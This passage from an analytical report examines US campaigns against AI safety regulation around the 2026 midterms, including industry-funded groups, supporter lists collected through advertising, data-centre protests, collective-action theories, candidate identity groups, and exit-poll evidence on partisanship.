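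Helping someone win a seat does not guarantee that they will oppose AI rules either. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida after the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, supported state AI regulations.

#### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Leading the Future paid for one advertisement that praised McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also ran advertisements that left out AI and appealed to opposite views of Donald Trump in different races.

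Leading the Future was also little known. In a Politico poll of 2,035 adults in April 2026, 9% said they had heard of it, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. The polling company, Public First, shares its name with the rival network. Some respondents probably claimed to recognise a name they did not know, so 9% may be too high. The group could elect candidates without having members, but it has had little chance to build the kind of public identity that the NRA spent decades creating among gun owners.

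An exception was a Kansas advertisement by the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, which promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it for their own benefit. Unlike Battiston and colleagues' optimistic speech, the advertisement named an opponent and a wrong that opponent would commit. The candidate it supported, Roger Marshall, lost, but White puts AI groups' spending on the race at only $81,000, so his defeat is weak evidence about whether such messages work.

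### Build American AI's list of supporters

Build American AI is the part of the network that most resembles a membership organisation. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters in early 2026, and Leading the Future's leaders later put the number close to a million. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements that collected sign-ups, a little over a dollar for each one. The advertisements produced roughly one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views.

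A list of half a million people is believable. Annenberg found that 8% of American adults, or about 21 million people, think the government has done too much to regulate AI, and half a million would be fewer than one in 40 of them. But the advertisements asked people to help America "beat China" or keep jobs at home, and one read "Congress must act now", so someone who wants strict federal regulation could easily have signed up. People who gave their contact details may never do anything else, and Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, called the list "vaporware".

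Build American AI also paid for endorsements that appeared personal. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian summary of Wired's reporting, says that marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. One earlier Instagram post carried an advertising label but did not at first name its sponsor.

The organisation's director, Nathan Leamer, had signed the 2024 veto letter as head of the Digital First Project. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that the project has no separate legal existence. More than 75% of the spending of the nonprofit behind it in 2022 and 2023 went to Targeted Victory, a political consultancy where Leamer had been a vice-president. His signature is therefore a different kind of evidence from the signature of a founder who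 runs her product on free models, although each counts as one name on the letter.

Build American AI appears to be modelled on Stand With Crypto, a group that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Stand With Crypto graded candidates on their policies, set up local chapters and visited Congress at least four times. Transformer argues that few of its members became effective organisers, but that it helped the industry speak for "crypto voters" as well as executives. A staged movement can influence legislators if they cannot tell how many of its members care about the issue.

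### Protests against data centres

Protests against data centres have much of what the campaigns against AI rules lack. A proposed building threatens a particular town, whose residents already share an identity and have places to meet. Their complaints are easy to see, such as noise, water use or higher electricity bills, and they can realistically win a planning vote. By election day, 43 cities had voted to restrict data centre development, according to Bloomberg's count. Each victory can also persuade people elsewhere that their own council might listen.

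This fits van Zomeren and colleagues' finding that injustice and efficacy predict action best when people face a sudden imposition. Requiring a distant laboratory to report incidents gives most people no comparable grievance. Groups such as open-source developers are exceptions because they think the requirement will affect them indirectly.

The comparison is limited because a count of cities does not show how many residents took part, who organised them or whether outside groups helped, and nobody measured residents' identification or anger. The industry has responded with its own organised persuasion. In August 2026, an AI advocacy group launched a campaign in battleground states to counter the backlash (Curi, 2026, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*).

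### How well the theories fit

Olson's theory and resource mobilisation explain the midterm spending best. A few donors with a lot at stake paid for most of it, and professionals did the work. Olson would have expected small startups to leave the fight against SB 1047 to Google and Meta, but more than 100 founders joined in. Their participation is only a mild problem for the theory, because signing a letter takes almost no effort and some may have signed to please an investor or incubator that asked them to.

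Identity and grievance explain more about the developers who opposed SB 1047. Many had worked together or shared free software before Wiener wrote the bill, which fits SIMCA's claim that identity comes first. But the bill may have led some founders to see themselves for the first time as a community under threat, as EMSICA would predict, and the letters do not show whether identity or grievance came first. These records do not test system justification theory, because none of them show whether opponents thought the economic order was fair.

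Counter-movement theory largely fits the timing of these campaigns. European executives wrote their letter as the AI Act neared adoption, and the campaign against SB 1047 grew after the bill passed the state Senate. The theory also applies to supporters of regulation. Carson told the Los Angeles Times that Leading the Future was "the forcing function" for Public First, meaning that the campaign against regulation prompted his group to campaign for it.

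### Telling popular support from staged support

Paid organisers do not make a campaign fake. Popular movements also buy advertisements, hire staff and hand out form letters. The useful question is how much members do that the organiser did not pay for, and several kinds of record could answer it:

- **Sign-ups when the advertising stops.** Build American AI could pause its advertisements in a random half of states for a month. If new sign-ups and letters to Congress almost stopped there, the campaign would depend on advertising.
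- **What members think they joined.** Researchers could interview a random sample of 400 people from the list, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points. They could ask whether people remember signing up, and whether they would support or oppose a law like the RAISE Act.
- **Effort.** Volunteering on a Saturday, testifying without pay or giving $20 every month is better evidence than an email address. Organisers can pay for travel, so researchers would need to ask who covered the costs.
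- **Small donations.** A popular campaign should receive money from many people who have no business interest in the outcome.
- **Letters in people's own words.** Identical text suggests that an organiser wrote it, though the sender may still agree with every word.
- **Disagreement with the funder.** Members with views of their own will sometimes oppose the people who pay the bills, as OpenAI's employees did with Brockman.

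The veto letter against SB 1047 meets these standards fairly well. Many signatories wrote their own messages, and some described a direct threat to their work, although signing took little effort and some signatories were professional advocates. Build American AI's list meets the standards poorly on the evidence so far, because its organisers paid for the advertisements that produced most of the names and have not published what those people did next. The same standards apply to Public First Action, whose finances are largely private, and to groups that oppose data centres.

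## Whether the models hold where identities are not partisan

Americans who oppose gun control can usually count on one political party, but opponents of AI safety rules can't, because about as many Democrats as Republicans say there is too much regulation, and each party has politicians on both sides. Polls can show whether opinion about AI rules is partisan, but not whether the models of collective action need it to be, which depends on the models themselves.

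None of the models requires a party. The social identity model (SIMCA) requires only a group that people identify with, which can be an opinion-based group. Among the climate sceptics whom Bliuc and colleagues surveyed, party identification did not predict group consciousness, although the sample was small. A movement without a party is therefore possible in principle. But parties give a lot of help to the movements they adopt, and opponents of AI rules have to find that help elsewhere.

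### What a party supplies

When a party takes a side on an issue, its members can rely on an identity they already have. A lifelong Republican who hears that her party opposes a gun law does not have to work out whether the law's other opponents are her kind of people. An opponent of AI rules has to draw on an identity from work, ideology or the internet, and many people who share that identity will disagree with him about the rules.

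Political parties also have permanent opponents. Campaigns against AI rules have instead targeted the sponsors of particular bills, such as Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, and the AI safety organisations that support them. Bores lost his primary in June 2026, and a campaign has to find a new target once it defeats the old one. Some opponents of AI rules blame the large AI laboratories, where other opponents work.

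Most people don't read bills, so they rely on cues from leaders they trust about which side to take. Opponents of AI rules get cues from investors such as Marc Andreessen and researchers such as Yann LeCun. These cues reach only people who already follow technology, and they conflict with cues from equally famous figures such as Geoffrey Hinton.

Finally, a party wins often enough for its supporters to expect to win again. Opponents of AI rules can point to Newsom's veto and Bores's defeat, but they lost the Senate vote on the moratorium by 99 to 1 and failed to stop laws in New York and Illinois. Their best reason for confidence may be how hard it is to pass a federal law. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told NDTV Profit that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That could make opponents optimistic without making them active, because Olson's free rider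 has even less reason to act if the Senate will probably block a bill anyway.

### Six identities that could replace party

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the closest thing to a pure opinion-based group among opponents of AI rules. It began on Twitter in 2022, when a loose group of users argued that faster technological growth is good for humanity and that markets handle its dangers better than governments. Its best-known advocate posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and founder of a computing start-up. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, both adopted the label. The name is a parody of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research, so accelerationists had a named opponent from the start. They complain that people who want to slow AI down are using exaggerated fears to take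 control of it.

No known survey has counted accelerationists. In Annenberg's data, people who expect AI to do good and also say there is too much regulation make up a little over 1% of adults, and many have probably never heard of e/acc. Accelerationists have posted online and held parties together, but no known membership organisation or protest against a bill carries the e/acc name. Signatories of the letter urging a veto of SB 1047 gave their job titles, so it is unclear how many would use the e/acc label. Like the participants in the *Sharing is caring* experiment, accelerationists may identify with their group without being more willing to act.

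Start-up founders have acted together, but only a small share of them took part. More than 130 signed Y Combinator's letter, and founders and chief executives were the largest group on the veto letter. They complained that rules written for giant companies would expose them to penalties or deprive them of free models. Y Combinator has funded more than 5,000 companies, so even if every founder on its letter came from a different one, fewer than 3% of those companies took part. Founders have also had help building a shared identity. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz began to champion start-ups as "Little Tech", much as the National Rifle Association had built an identity for gun owners. Unlike start-ups, however, gun owners did not depend on their champion for investment.

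Open-source developers are probably the strongest candidate for a non-partisan group that would organise against AI regulation. GitHub reports hundreds of millions of accounts, but most of their owners have never published an AI model, so the number with a direct stake in AI rules is much smaller and unknown. Developers' specific objection to SB 1047 was that it made them answerable for what strangers did with their models. They also have experience of fighting laws. Free-software groups campaigned for years against a European directive on software patents, which the European Parliament rejected in 2005 by 648 votes to 14. Large companies that wanted the patents had come to prefer no directive to a heavily amended one, so the developers were only partly responsible for its defeat.

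The same identity can also turn developers against AI companies. In 2022, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, claiming that an AI coding tool reproduced open-source code without crediting its authors. A developer who shares that complaint has little reason to help AI companies defeat a safety law.

Heavy AI users are far more numerous, but few have a grievance against regulation. Only 5% to 6% told Annenberg that the government had done too much. They have acted together over the loss of a model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested online, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. A law that took away a popular model might provoke a similar reaction, but the RAISE Act's effects are much harder for a user to notice.

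The number of libertarians depends on the definition. The Public Religion Research Institute classed 7% of Americans as consistent libertarians in 2013, while the Libertarian Party's presidential candidate won less than 1% of the vote in 2024. Their objection to AI rules comes closest to a moral conviction, because they can argue that licensing software amounts to licensing speech. In the 1990s, programmers known as cypherpunks, many of them libertarians, acted on this principle by sharing encryption code to challenge American export controls, which the government relaxed in 2000.

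Libertarians have so far written about AI more than they have organised around it. For example, *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes the backlash against data centres as a "moral panic". Libertarians also have a reason to distrust pre-emption, the main proposal of the campaign against state rules, because it moves power from the states to Washington.

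The identity with the most potential members is that of an American in a race with China. The grievance is that safety rules at home give China the lead, and Build American AI used this message to collect sign-ups. People who want strict AI rules are Americans too, so national identity can separate the two sides only if people come to see the rules as disloyal, and there is little sign of that. Greta Joynes, a Republican who co-chairs a lobbying firm's technology practice, said that in the midterms "beat China" "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). This is one lobbyist's impression after poor results for her party, and nobody has published a test of the message.

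One person can hold several of these identities. A founder who publishes open models may also call himself an accelerationist, for example, so adding up the sizes of the groups could count some people more than once.

### What the 2026 exit polls can show

The main evidence that AI has become a partisan issue comes from the midterm elections. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. These voters, 56% of the total, reportedly backed Democrats by about 65% to 33%. President Trump opposes most AI regulation, so views on regulation may also follow party lines, though these figures concern only data centres.

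Published accounts disagree on what the question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centres, whereas Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it was about "AI and data centers". If the second description is right, a voter worried about losing her job to AI would have given the same answer as one worried about noise from a data centre. On either description, the question did not mention rules for AI models. It also did not ask which side voters were on, so someone who wanted a data centre for its tax revenue could have called the issue crucial. There were probably few such voters, since 76% opposed having a data centre in their community.

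Voters may call an issue a "major factor" without considering it a top priority. Only 3% of voters in an NBC poll in October named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. Reason replies that voters mostly dislike data centres because of electricity prices, and that the cost of living was the most common top concern in the same poll. That is a fair point, but if the objection is to electricity prices, the exit poll is an even weaker guide to opinion on AI safety.

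The 65–33 split also has to be compared with the vote as a whole. In ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), men divided evenly and women backed Democrats by 58% to 40%, which gives a total of about 54% to 44%. If NBC's voters divided in the same way, the shares who called the issue crucial or major were roughly:

- Democratic voters: 0.56 × 65 / 54 = 67%
- Republican voters: 0.56 × 33 / 44 = 42%

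The 25-point difference is large, but four in ten Republican voters is also a large share for an issue that supposedly belongs to the other party.

The difference could have arisen in two ways. Worry about AI and data centres may have led people to vote for Democrats. Or people who were already going to vote for Democrats, because of prices or Trump, may have adopted an issue that Democratic candidates kept raising. Voters answer an exit poll only once, so either process could produce the same figures.

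Some evidence supports the first explanation. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. Of those who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote Democratic in the House election and 25% Republican. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but these controls may not capture how much people disliked Trump or how much of the Democratic campaign they had seen.

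Other evidence suggests that the issue changed few Republicans' votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) estimates that 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, up from 5% in 2024, though it warns that people misremember past votes. Reason reports that Democrats who advertised about data centres tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because their Republican opponents had also turned against data centres. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such ads.

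Voters in Republican areas also backed local restrictions. According to Talking Points Memo, 40 of 41 ballot measures passed, in places as different as California, Kansas and North Dakota. The issue may have helped Democrats without becoming theirs alone.

### Which party people trust on AI

Early in 2026, neither party had an advantage with voters on AI. NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March. Particle.news' *NBC Poll* reports that 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19% chose Democrats, 33% chose neither and 24% thought the parties were about the same. In April, 51% of the 1,001 registered voters in a Fox News (2026) poll preferred Democrats on AI and 46% preferred Republicans, a gap within the margin of error.

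The two polls look different mainly because 57% of NBC's respondents gave an answer that favoured neither party, while only about 3% of Fox's respondents did not choose one. The Fox question probably pushed people to pick a side. In that poll, 13% of Republicans picked the Democrats, and independents preferred the Democrats by 54% to 46%.

By November, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The advocacy group Climate Power released the poll, and its president has described data centres as an opportunity for candidates, so a poll from a neutral source would be better evidence. No comparable poll has asked which party voters trust to write safety rules for AI models.

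Politicians have not divided along party lines on AI safety either. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, and Public First backed her. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, said federal law should preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". A voter who wanted to follow her party on the issue would have trouble identifying its position.

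### Whether voters follow their party's cues

Researchers test party influence by describing a policy and randomly varying which party supports it. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found that American students judged a welfare policy almost entirely by which party backed it. No known experiment has varied party support for an AI safety rule in this way, and Battiston and colleagues gave the politician in their speeches no party.

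Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could describe a law like the RAISE Act and attribute it to Republicans, Democrats or neither party. If 70% of Republicans supported the law under one label and 60% under another, surveying about 350 Republicans per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Data centres offer a rough natural test. Trump strongly supported building them, but 52% of Republicans in the August survey opposed having one in their community. Politicians then followed voters. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Trump's support may still partly explain why fewer Republicans than Democrats (76%) were opposed.

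Parties may find it easier to shape opinion on AI safety rules than on data centres. People can see a data centre and read their own electricity bill, so they can form an opinion without a party's guidance. Hardly anyone has direct experience of a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. If a Republican president called that deadline a Democratic attack on American companies, many of his supporters would have no other information about it.

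### How opinion on climate change became partisan

Climate change was not always a partisan issue. In Gallup's polls in the late 1990s, roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so.

*The Role of Political Attention in Moderating the Association between Political Identities* (Kenny, 2020) describes a similar, later change in Britain. In the 2000s, the Conservative leader David Cameron campaigned on the slogan "Vote Blue, Go Green", which put pressure on the Labour government to adopt climate policies. After Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, sceptical Conservative MPs began describing climate policies as needless taxes and state interference, and associating them with the European Union. Cameron became prime minister in 2010, and about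 18 months later his chancellor, George Osborne, told the party conference that Britain would not save the planet by putting itself out of business. In a survey in late 2016 and early 2017, 71% of people who had voted to remain in the EU thought climate change was definitely happening, compared with 53% of those who had voted to leave.

Kenny used the 2016 British Election Study to examine how this division arose. Among people who paid the least attention to politics, Remainers and Leavers did not differ significantly in their belief that humans cause climate change, but the gap grew with attention. Labour supporters who followed politics closely were more likely to believe that humans cause climate change than those who did not, while attentive supporters of the Conservatives and the UK Independence Party (UKIP) were less likely to. Kenny attributes much of the division to politicians and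 the media, since people can follow politicians' cues only if they hear them. A single survey cannot rule out other explanations, such as that committed partisans both pay more attention to politics and hold more one-sided views.

Several of the same conditions apply to AI rules. A wealthy industry opposes some of the rules, its allies emphasise cost and competitiveness, and the parties started from broad agreement. Opinion can also divide on an issue that few people consider a priority. Between 2010 and 2018, only about one Briton in ten named the environment among the country's three most important issues, yet opinion on climate change divided. So opinion on AI could also divide, even though only 3% of Americans put data centres first.

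In the climate dispute, American conservative groups spent years trying to discredit scientists, and Republican politicians grew steadily more sceptical while almost all Democratic ones accepted the science. In the AI dispute, by contrast, some of the best-known warnings come from the people who run the AI companies, which makes it harder to dismiss the risk as an invention of the industry's enemies. AI safety rules also place a much smaller burden on ordinary people than a carbon tax does.

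The party gap in wanting more AI regulation is as wide as some of the gaps over climate, but few people in either party say there is too much AI regulation. Opinion on AI would start to resemble opinion on climate if the share of Republicans who say there is too much rose well above its present 7% to 9%. Kenny's results suggest that this rise would appear first among Republicans who follow politics closely, since they would hear a change in their party's message before others did.

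### Which of the models' assumptions hold

In the table, "met" means that campaign records or surveys support the assumption for at least one group of opponents. It does not mean that most opponents fit the model.

| Assumption | Model | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule affects a group whose members had ties before the dispute | SIMCA | Met | Founders and open-source developers shared networks and software before SB 1047. |
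| Opponents who identify more strongly with the group are more likely to act | SIMCA | Unknown | Nobody has measured identification among both active and inactive opponents. |
| Opponents think the rule wrongs their group | SIMCA and EMSICA | Met | Developers and founders wrote this in their letters, though opponents who stayed silent may not agree. |
| Opponents believe that they can win by acting together | SIMCA and EMSICA | Unknown | They have won and lost, and no survey has asked what they expect. |
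| Anger at a particular rule draws in people with no earlier ties | EMSICA | Unknown | Build American AI's advertisements attracted many names, but nobody has asked those people what they were angry about. |
| Some people define themselves by their opposition | Opinion-based groups | Met | Accelerationists do, but their number is unknown and they have done little together offline. |
| Opponents see the rule as morally wrong, whatever it costs | Extended SIMCA | Unknown | Libertarian arguments fit, but most messages on the veto letter predicted practical harm. |
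| People act for the group and not for pay | All of the psychological models | Unmet in the largest campaigns | A few donors paid for most of the 2026 campaign, and professionals ran it. The 2024 letters fit better. |
| Opponents belong to the same party | None | Unmet | Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to say "too much", and no model needs them to differ. |
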